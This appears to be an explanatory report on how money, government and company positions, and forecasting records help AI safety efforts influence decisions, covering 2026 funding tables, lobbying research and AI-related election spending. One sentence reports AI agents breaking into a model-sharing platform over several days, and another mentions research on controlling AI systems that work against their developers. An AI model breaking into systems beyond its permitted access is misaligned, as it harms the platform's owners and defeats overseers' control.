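# Which Resources Make AI Safety Efforts More Likely to Influence Outcomes

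## Money, positions and track records, and what counts as influence

AI safety efforts are organised work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms include biological or computer attacks that AI makes easier, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Some of the work is technical. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. Epoch AI measures how fast the technology is advancing. Other groups draft policy or campaign in public, and the companies that build AI also employ safety staff. Much of the field's money and many of its people come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

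Most AI safety work reduces harm only if somebody else acts on it. A laboratory may find a flaw in a model, but the company that owns the model decides whether to delay its release, and a legislature decides whether to require tests. People in the field therefore look for resources, meaning things they can hold and use to influence such decisions. The three that come up most often are money, positions and track records. Money covers grants to research and advocacy groups as well as political spending. Positions are posts in a government, on a company's board or on its staff whose holders make decisions or advise those who do. Placement means helping someone into such a post through a fellowship, a nomination or a condition on a grant. A track record is a forecaster's past predictions, scored against what happened.

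Money can buy some other resources. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the grant platform Manifund, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had spent about $5.7 million by November 1, 2026 on 95 grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A grant like that pays for a person's time, but it does not get them a job in a ministry, and no grant can buy a record of accurate predictions after the fact.

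### From a resource to an outcome

Access is the chance to make a case to someone who makes or shapes a decision. A grant, appointment or forecast has influence if the decision-maker would have chosen differently without it. An outcome is what happens in the world afterwards, such as a safer system or an avoided accident.

People often confuse access, influence and better outcomes. An adviser who sees a minister every week has access, but if the minister already meant to require safety tests, the adviser has had no influence on that decision, even though the law is what the adviser wanted. If the adviser did change the minister's mind, but companies then run the tests so carelessly that they catch nothing, the adviser has had influence without improving the outcome. Outcomes can also be good without any influence from safety efforts, as when a company drops a risky product because nobody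 buys it.

Five steps separate a resource from an outcome. For example, a nonprofit might want a government to require outside testing of AI models before release. The chances below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

1. Capacity: the nonprofit finds people able to write a workable testing rule (0.5).
2. Access: those people get to put the rule to the officials drafting the law (0.4).
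3. A changed decision: the officials adopt a requirement they would otherwise have left out (0.2).
4. A decision carried out: an agency hires testers and enforces the requirement (0.5).
5. Less harm: the testing prevents damage that would otherwise have occurred (0.5).

The chance that every step succeeds is the product, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. The effort may still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. If a donor pays for enough excellent staff to make capacity certain, the product rises to 0.02. If the donor could also guarantee access, it would reach 0.05, but more spending on capacity or access could not raise it further, because both chances would already be 1. If officials are nearly immovable, so that the chance of a changed decision is 0.02 instead of 0.2, certain capacity and certain access together yield only 0.005, half the nonprofit's original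 chance.

Doubling the chance of success at any one step doubles the product, but the steps differ in how much room they have for improvement and how hard it is to improve them. Money acts most directly on capacity. A position mostly provides access, and a person with the authority to decide can skip the step of persuading someone else. A track record should matter when officials are deciding whom to believe, provided they care about past accuracy. The model also ignores efforts that backfire and make a decision worse, and it treats decisions as all-or-nothing when most laws are compromises.

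Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the field's largest philanthropic funder, is limited mainly by staff time, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It describes the dollars it gives as a proxy for the opportunities it is finding, and progress on the problems as its actual goal. Newcomers can still be short of money even when a large laboratory has enough. When the grantmaking.ai project gave away $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91 and 33 received funding, according to Manifund.

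### How much money there is

The table gives Manifund's figures for AI safety giving by philanthropic funders as of November 1, 2026. For funders that support several causes, Manifund tries to count only the AI safety part.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
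| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Stated maximum across its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | The fund's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communications |
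| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly money left in its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2025 total is much more reliable, since most of it comes from published grant lists. The least certain large figure for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation's. The Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients.

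The 2026 total counts some dollars twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2 million of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons. Even if every dollar BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient, these overlaps would come to about $16 million, under 1 percent of the total.

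Counting donors is more misleading than counting dollars. Coefficient draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, alongside $34 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and both men support Lightcone Commons. Coefficient has been bringing in other donors, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from outside the couple's foundation, though that covers all its causes, including global health. Coefficient's share of the funding in the table would fall from roughly 72 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in 2026 if the softer forecasts come true.

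Coefficient Giving's own accounts do not quite match the $409 million. It reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2025 figure covers a narrower set of work than Coefficient's AI fund, but it is more than the $324 million its public database shows for that entire fund in 2025. Manifund reached $409 million by adding a second fund, for global catastrophic risks, whose grants may not all concern AI. The true figure for 2025 could be higher or lower. The database also lacks some of the biggest recent grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

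The table also counts commitments rather than spending. Redwood's recent grant of more than $70 million runs over two years and Epoch's $68 million over three, so part of the billion dollars committed in 2026 will pay salaries in 2028 or later. The table leaves out government research budgets, AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and political money, such as the $40 million that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards.

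### Wealth from company shares

A much larger sum may come from Anthropic, its employees and its co-founders. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) divides the promised giving into three channels. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns, a stake worth about $74 billion at the closing price on November 23. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company will match with roughly $53 billion more (both at a share price of $95). The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

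Excluding the founders' part, the promises were worth about $156 billion when the shares stood near $95, and $144 billion four days later, when the price was $87.64. That $12 billion drop is more than six times the total in the 2026 table.

Little of this money is available yet. Most shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders must wait up to a year. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced when it will pay anything out. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that don't have to pay a minimum amount to working charities each year.

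No one has set the money aside for AI safety, either. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that advocates for other causes, including global health and animal welfare, hope for a share. Anthropic's own recent gifts have gone to Bay Area charities and to research on jobs. Still, even a small share would matter. One percent of $144 billion is $1.44 billion, compared with the $1.85 billion that all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Pollard also cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, for all causes. That estimate covers only what donors intend to give, and Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic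 step".

The OpenAI Foundation shows how much less an organization can give than it owns. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI equity, and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about one dollar for every four thousand it held. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation began the year with $14 million and gained its stake only when OpenAI restructured in the autumn. By late September 2026, it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programs. The Foundation lists AI resilience as one of three priorities, with curing diseases as another, so most of its fortune may never go to AI safety.

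Some groups will refuse part of the money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in March 2026 that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions (*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). The reason is conflicts of interest, which are most serious for organisations that check the companies' safety claims. Epoch, by contrast, accepts money from large AI laboratories.

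### Why influence is hard to measure

What the $160 million for Resolution changed depends on what Irving and colleagues would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They might have found another donor, started smaller, or stayed in their old jobs. Another donor is more likely to step in when more money is available, so the same grant may make less difference in 2028 than in 2026. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, had concluded even before Anthropic's share sale that a dollar given before the new money arrives is worth more than one given after.

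Funders choose groups they expect to succeed, and governments tend to appoint people whose views they already like, so later success is weak evidence that the grant or appointment caused it. A fair comparison requires similar groups that didn't get the money, or similar decisions that nobody tried to influence. Researchers can sometimes find these for ordinary lobbying, but rarely for AI, where there are only a handful of laws and companies to compare.

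The other obstacle is that the worst harms have not happened and may never happen. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare malaria deaths in places with and without them. If ten years pass without an AI catastrophe, that could be because the efforts worked or because the danger was always small. Smaller incidents supply some data. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate independently. It takes judgement to say whether the precautions that would stop such a break-in would also stop something far worse. In the invented example, then, records can help estimate the chances of the steps up to a decision being carried out, but the last 0.5 remains close to a guess.

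This section starts with evidence on lobbying in other policy fields, because the record there is longer. It then covers the 2026 elections and the histories of AI safety grants, government careers and company posts. The rest covers forecasters' scores, tests of whether decision-makers use forecasts, the political reaction to AI safety funders, and those funders' own evaluations, in that order.

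## Studies of lobbying money and personal connections in other policy fields

Political scientists have studied lobbying in the United States for decades, mostly in long-established fields such as farming, trade and health care. They have three main theories of what the money does: it buys votes, it buys meetings, or it pays for work that helps legislators who already agree with the group. If money buys votes, it should go to undecided legislators. If it buys meetings, it should go to whoever controls the bill. If it works by helping allies, a donor can skip campaign contributions and hire researchers.

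### Buying votes

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, found at best mixed evidence for the vote-buying theory, in which a group contributes to a legislator's campaign and the legislator votes the group's way in return. No court would enforce such a bargain, so either party could break it once the other had delivered. One of the most careful studies they discuss, by Stratmann, found that farm groups gave money shortly before key votes on farm bills and selectively again afterwards, which looks like payment. But the groups raised their contributions by only about $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 during the 1990 one, and it is hard to believe that a member of Congress would sell a vote for so little. The median contribution from a political action committee (PAC), a fund that gives to candidates, was also well under $1,000, and PACs gave most to legislators who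 already agreed with them.

Voting records are hard to interpret because PACs favour their allies. Legislators who take farm money and vote for farm bills may simply represent farmers. Conversely, if groups give mainly to waverers and the money does sway them, the recipients may vote no more favourably than reliable allies who got nothing. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes both problems and cites a survey of campaign finance research in which more than 75 percent of the findings were inconclusive or pointed in opposite directions. The voting studies therefore provide little evidence that contributions buy votes, but they could have missed a real effect.

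### Does the richer side win?

Most proposals never reach a vote, and money might matter earlier or later in the process. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) therefore studied final policy outcomes. They drew lobbying organisations at random from federal disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from famous ones, such as permanent normal trade relations with China, to obscure ones, such as what Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, sorted the participants into 214 "sides" that each wanted the same result, and followed every issue for about four years.

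After four years, policy had not changed at all on 58 of the 98 issues. Resources barely predicted who got what they wanted. For individual organisations, the correlations between success and measures such as lobbying spending, PAC contributions and membership ran from −0.04 to 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The combined resources of each side predicted success little better. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more to campaigns won 47 percent.

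Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons. First, rich and poor groups often work together. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3 percent excise tax paid for the whole campaign but recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to represent it publicly. The campaign failed. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so a mixed coalition hides any advantage its richest members have. Second, a strong push from one side mobilises the opposition. Resources for and against change tended to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.4 both where policy changed and where it did not.

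Success should therefore depend on a side's resources relative to its opponents'. The researchers modeled that comparison statistically, holding constant some other factors such as allies in government, and estimated the following chances of success after two years.

| The side's goal | What differs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing policy | Resource advantage at the 20th or the 80th percentile | 76% or 94% |
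| Change the policy | Resource advantage at the 20th or the 80th percentile | 17% or 32% |
| Keep the existing policy | Administration not pushing for change, or pushing for it | 88% or 29% |
| Change the policy | Administration not defending the policy, or defending it | 24% or 6% |

Resources seem to help here. After four years, though, the advantage had disappeared for challengers and was only about half as strong for defenders. The position of the president's administration made a larger difference, although some of that may be because presidents can stay out of fights they expect to lose.

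The lopsided contests suggest that money is better at blocking policy change than at producing it. Defenders of existing policy had far more resources than their opponents on seven issues, and they kept the policy on six. Challengers had far more on twelve issues, and policy changed on five. That is 42 percent, close to the 40 percent rate of change across all 80 issues the researchers plotted for this comparison. With only nineteen lopsided cases, the difference between defenders' and challengers' success rates could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the general advantage of existing policy.

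A fight over AIDS drugs shows that other factors can outweigh money. Several citizen groups wanted to let manufacturers make generic versions for Africa without paying the patent holders. One of them, ACT UP, had no lobbyists and reported no paid staff, while the opposition included the drug industry's main trade association. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

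These results do not prove that money is harmless or useless. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so a group that won a policy in 1985 and spent the next fifteen years defending it would appear to have benefited from inertia. The sample also omits problems that no organisation had the resources to raise, and it probably undercounts disputes confined to agencies or courts.

Another possibility is that total resources cancel out while a few powerful groups still get their way. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses this idea to reconcile the 98-issue study with work by Gilens, who found that the positions of top interest groups affect which policies the government adopts. The 98-issue study provides little support for this explanation. Baumgartner and colleagues counted how many organisations on each side were in *Fortune*'s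 list of the 25 most powerful lobbies, and found no relationship between that number and success. On seventeen issues, lobbies on the list opposed one another.

Lobbyists may be doing well even if policy does not change on 60 percent of issues. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that movement on 40 percent of issues is impressive by Washington standards, and that change tends to come suddenly after years of stalemate. Lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it. An organisation that funds a campaign for two years and then judges it by results will usually see a failure, whether or not the work was good. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same issues to examine whether the original winners are still winning.

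### Buying meetings

A campaign contribution might get a donor the chance to argue for a legislator's vote, even if it cannot buy the vote itself. Kalla and Broockman tested this with an experiment, which avoids the problem that donors and legislators choose each other. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical by requesting meetings with 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet cosponsored it. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns had agreed to attend.

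The researchers grouped similar offices in threes and randomly picked one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as "active political donors". The other two received an email calling the visitors "concerned constituents". The emails were otherwise the same. The donor email did not include names, amounts, or whether anyone had given to that particular legislator.

| Who the office offered | Donors revealed | Described as constituents |
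|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Describing the visitors as donors got them meetings with more senior people, but not more meetings. Differences as large as those in the first two rows would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. However, they rest on few offices. The donor group had about 64 offices and the other group about 127, so the first row amounts to eight offices against three. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size could be quite different from fivefold.

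The experiment measures how an office responds to learning that visitors are donors, which is not quite the same as the effect of donating. An office might have taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO itself cared more about the bill. The treatment was also very mild. A donor who hands over a large cheque in person presumably gets more attention than an anonymous group described in one line of an email. But the experiment covered only one party, one bill and one group, and it does not show that local officials or civil servants would respond the same way.

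The experiment also does not show whether there was any influence on legislators' decisions. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of them had never answered the meeting request. The bill never came to a vote. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could not have detected even a fairly large effect on legislators' decisions to cosponsor.

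*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a newer study based on foreign lobbying records, starts from the view that access has little value in itself but can matter a great deal when bills are later drafted and amended. According to the study, legislators need electoral support and useful information about policy. Groups that cannot offer money may be able to offer information.

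### Helping allies

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists provide a "legislative subsidy" to legislators who are short of time and staff. Lobbyists might write a policy analysis, draft an amendment or work out how colleagues will vote. The theory is meant to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which had puzzled researchers since the 1960s. That habit makes no sense if lobbyists are trying to buy votes or change minds.

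In their model, a legislator divides a fixed amount of effort between one issue, A, and everything else. The lobbyist makes that effort go further without changing how much the legislator cares about A. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 of them on AI testing (the numbers here are invented). A lobbyist then does 20 hours of work that the office would otherwise have done itself. The office now has the equivalent of 120 hours, and if its priorities stay the same, it will spend a fifth of them, 24 hours, on AI testing. The lobbyist's 20 hours of work have therefore added 4 hours on the issue. The same help would add 12 hours at an office that already spends 60 percent of its time on AI testing, so the lobbyist should prefer the stronger ally.

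Lobbyists can do better by tying their help to the legislator's own effort, like a donor who offers a matching grant. If a lobbyist contributes an hour for every hour the office spends on AI testing, and the office still spends its original 20 hours, the total is 40 hours. The match may also lead the office to move staff from other subjects. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works this way, because legislators must contribute things lobbyists cannot, including a vote, a committee seat and relationships with colleagues.

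This theory predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach opponents or the uncommitted, and that among allies they will favour the most productive offices, such as those of committee leaders. It also predicts that legislators will welcome groups with no votes or campaign money to offer if their work is useful. This matters for charities because US tax law bars those that receive tax-deductible gifts from donating to candidates. Hall and Deardorff cite Berry, who argues that a reputation for accurate research gives citizen groups an advantage over other lobbies.

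Surveys show that lobbyists concentrate on allies, but Hall and Deardorff designed their theory to explain that pattern, so the surveys are not an independent test of it. The later 98-issue study by Baumgartner and colleagues is more useful. About 40 percent of the 2,221 advocates they identified were government officials, working with outside groups that wanted the same thing. In their simple comparison of sides, the number of mid-ranking allies, such as committee leaders and department-level appointees, was the only resource with a consistently positive link to success, though the correlations were small, at most 0.18. Allies among ordinary members of Congress did not help, and neither did allies at the very top, perhaps because both sides often had them.

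That fits the prediction about productive offices, but it doesn't show that the lobbyists' help caused their success. Committee leaders may succeed without any help, and lobbyists may choose officials who are already about to win. A convincing test would be to give research support to a random selection of sympathetic offices and compare what they achieved with what the others did. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the theory to the oversight of government agencies, where outside help should be especially valuable because challenging a regulator takes substantial resources and legislators have little capacity to do it.

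### Knowing people and knowing the subject

Many lobbyists once worked in government, and employers could be paying them for their contacts or for their knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying former congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses a contact in power but keeps their knowledge of policy and procedure. These lobbyists had an immediate and lasting drop in revenue, averaging 24 percent.

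Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used half-yearly reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists who had lost a contact in Congress with other former staff whose contacts were still there. They also allowed for changes over time that affected everyone connected to the same party and chamber, such as a party's loss of its majority. The Senate result depends on 88 lobbyists, whose typical loss was about $182,000 a year. The researchers found no sign that these lobbyists' revenue was already falling before the senator left. Losing a contact was costly if the contact sat on the Senate's Finance or Appropriations committee or the House Ways and Means Committee, but had no detectable effect otherwise.

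This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections to powerful people, but it doesn't show that those connections change policy. A client might pay for introductions that alter nothing, because it overestimates their value or wants to show its shareholders that it is doing something. Lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of the revenue. Some of that probably reflects expertise and some reflects other contacts, since the study counted only politicians for whom the lobbyist had worked. The study covers only lobbyists at firms for hire, because the reports do not show how much an individual lobbyist employed by a company or nonprofit brings in. Most AI safety advocates who lobby from inside a nonprofit would therefore have been outside the sample.

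*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to the new committees' subjects. A lobbyist who sold only knowledge of health policy would have little reason to follow a senator to a defence committee. But the study also found a group of experts whom politicians listened to across party lines. It concludes that both contacts and knowledge matter, though lobbyists earn a more consistent premium for contacts.

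In an earlier version of the work, Bertrand and colleagues inferred connections from lobbyists' campaign donations. This measure is less direct than a former job, because a lobbyist might donate to meet a politician they don't already know. As with the revenue study, the premium is a market price, so it would not reflect the influence of an expert who changes a senator's mind once, for free.

### Persuading voters

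Money can also influence legislators through elections. In theory, a group with enough money could replace its opponents or frighten them into changing their positions. Both depend largely on whether campaign spending wins votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts some voters and not others, and researchers compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote.

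Across the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The data were consistent with an effect as large as one vote for every 175. The nine new experiments, run with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016, found an average effect of zero. They were important because the earlier studies of personal contact were few and imprecise.

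Contact more than two months before the election did move opinion by about 2 points when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had gone when they measured again later. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day most voters have heard the arguments and fallen back on their party. If so, campaigns should do better where voters have no party label to rely on. In ballot measures they did, with an average effect of about 3 points. The average in party primaries was higher, about 4.5 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. The paper treats persuasion in primaries as established, and some individual experiments show it, but the average is much less certain than the one for ballot measures.

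Good targeting can help even in a general election. Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters, then focused on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. This approach takes money and skill, and it worked only in some elections.

These experiments measure how contact affects the people who receive it. They don't cover choosing better candidates, getting supporters to turn out or shifting news coverage. The evidence is also thinner on television and online advertising than on mail and canvassing, which makes it harder to judge the AI super PACs of 2026, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on advertising. Studies that look only at money already spent would also miss any effect of threatened spending. A legislator may respond to a threat even if the spending would have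 lost them few votes. In their paper on access, Kalla and Broockman suggest that politicians may be attentive to donors partly to stop them from giving to an opponent.

### What carries over to AI policy

All of these studies concern American politics, and most concern Congress. They don't show how to influence a company that is deciding whether to release a model. A few features of AI policy make some of the findings more applicable to AI legislation and others less.

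The AI industry is rich, so any large campaign by safety groups will probably meet a large response. Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources cancelled out in this situation. The sides may also be mixed, as they were on many of the 98 issues. For example, Anthropic, an AI company, gave money to Public First Action, which supports safeguards. Coalitions that include citizen groups can also defeat business opposition. On the sixteen issues where such coalitions faced only business groups, business won nine and the coalitions won seven.

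The advantage of existing policy can help either side in AI debates. A group that wants a new testing requirement has to change the law, and the 98-issue study suggests that its chances in any two-year period are low. But where states have already passed AI rules, the companies that want Congress to override them are the ones seeking change. Safety groups may therefore achieve more with the same money by defending such rules than by seeking new ones. The administration's position would probably matter more than the money in either case.

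Public attention to AI is rising, and attention may make policy change more likely. Among the 98 issues, policy changed on 19 of the 34 most prominent (56%) and 21 of the other 64 (33%). But the researchers' test across four levels of prominence was not statistically significant, and journalists may cover issues where policy is already about to change. Attention could also make AI a partisan issue. Voters who now judge AI proposals on their merits might then follow their party, which would make them as hard to persuade as they are in general elections.

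The shortage of people who understand AI is the strongest reason to expect AI policy to differ from other fields. A congressional office with nobody who can assess an AI testing rule should gain more from outside help than an office with ten health policy specialists would from another briefing. Both parties may also be more willing to listen to AI experts while there are few of them. But the subsidy theory implies that an office needs someone able to use the help, and many offices may not have one. AI companies also employ a large share of the experts and can offer legislators the same help. No study cited here examines what happens when a safety group and a company both offer to do an office's technical work.

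## Election results: what AI political spending achieved in 2026

The 2026 American elections were the first in which groups on both sides of the AI debate spent tens of millions of dollars. They worked mainly through super PACs, which are not allowed to coordinate with the candidates they support. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the groups that favour AI regulation claimed success, though it is much less clear how much their money affected the results.

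### The two sides

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state AI laws, known as preemption. It supports Democrats through one committee, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission.

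Its main rival, Public First, also has an arm for each party. It is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It wants binding rules for the most advanced AI developers. Anthropic's $40 million went to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donations not be used on elections. Public First Action still sent nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The $10 million could have come from other donors, so the transfer doesn't show that anyone broke the condition. But a large gift for lobbying and advertising frees up other money for elections.

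Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, usually count as part of the safety side, though their aims differ. Tech workers and teachers' unions fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classes both as populist groups that object mainly to who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

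### How much each side spent

Groups favouring regulation appear to have outspent the industry side in the federal races. By November 6, the news site Transformer's tracker had recorded $72.3 million in spending for or against candidates, with $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from the industry side. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a second tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two trackers probably include slightly different sets of committees. Both totals are provisional because the committees' post-election reports were not due until December 3.

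Some much larger figures measure money given or raised rather than money spent on candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including gifts to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that two months later the research group OpenSecrets could find only a little over $75 million in federal filings. Pledges, and affiliates that don't file with the federal regulator, might explain the difference.

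Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the trackers. If Leading the Future raised $75 million and finished with a little over $20 million, it used about $55 million, roughly twice what Transformer recorded for the entire industry side. Some of that presumably paid for staff and polling, and some went to a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which a federal tracker would not count. Sledge's analysis also found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this violates disclosure rules. The safety side's lead may therefore be smaller than it looks. Meta's super PACs had also prepared to spend $65 million on state races, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), and no safety group is known to have had a comparable sum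 for state elections.

### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one House race, the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

Estimates of the money spent to support him vary more. Sledge's total implies about $13 million from Public First, while Stan gives about $15 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs. The $19 million probably includes spending by allied groups such as Dream NYC, whose donors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

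Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher benefited from a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and had no big AI money. He also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

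Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thinks the attack backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he argues that the backlash carried Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. He also points out that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the defeat, which he takes as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the loss. But the group had little to celebrate either way, because the winner also wanted regulation. Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework. Bores told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ..."

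Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks both networks fell short because Leading the Future failed to keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat and Public First could not say it had elected a champion. In *The Flood*, Leicht is harder on the safety side, arguing that it spent $19 million and ended up with the presumptive nominee. He expects the people who ran the campaign to reply that, without a response, Leading the Future would have gained a reputation for ending the careers of politicians it dislikes.

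A single result cannot settle this, because Bores's vote reflects the attacks, the publicity they brought him and the ads in his favour, and nobody knows how he would have done without them. The seat itself mattered little for AI policy, since Lasher and Bores wanted similar laws. If the $20 million or more had any large effect, it was on politicians elsewhere who were watching.

### Money in other primaries

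Industry money may have mattered more in crowded primaries with lesser-known candidates. In Texas, American Mission helped three candidates win Republican nominations. It spent about $747,000 on one of them, Chris Gober, which was nearly half of the advertising on his behalf (The Texas Tribune, 2026). That could have made a difference, although Gober might have won anyway or found other donors. In Illinois, however, AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

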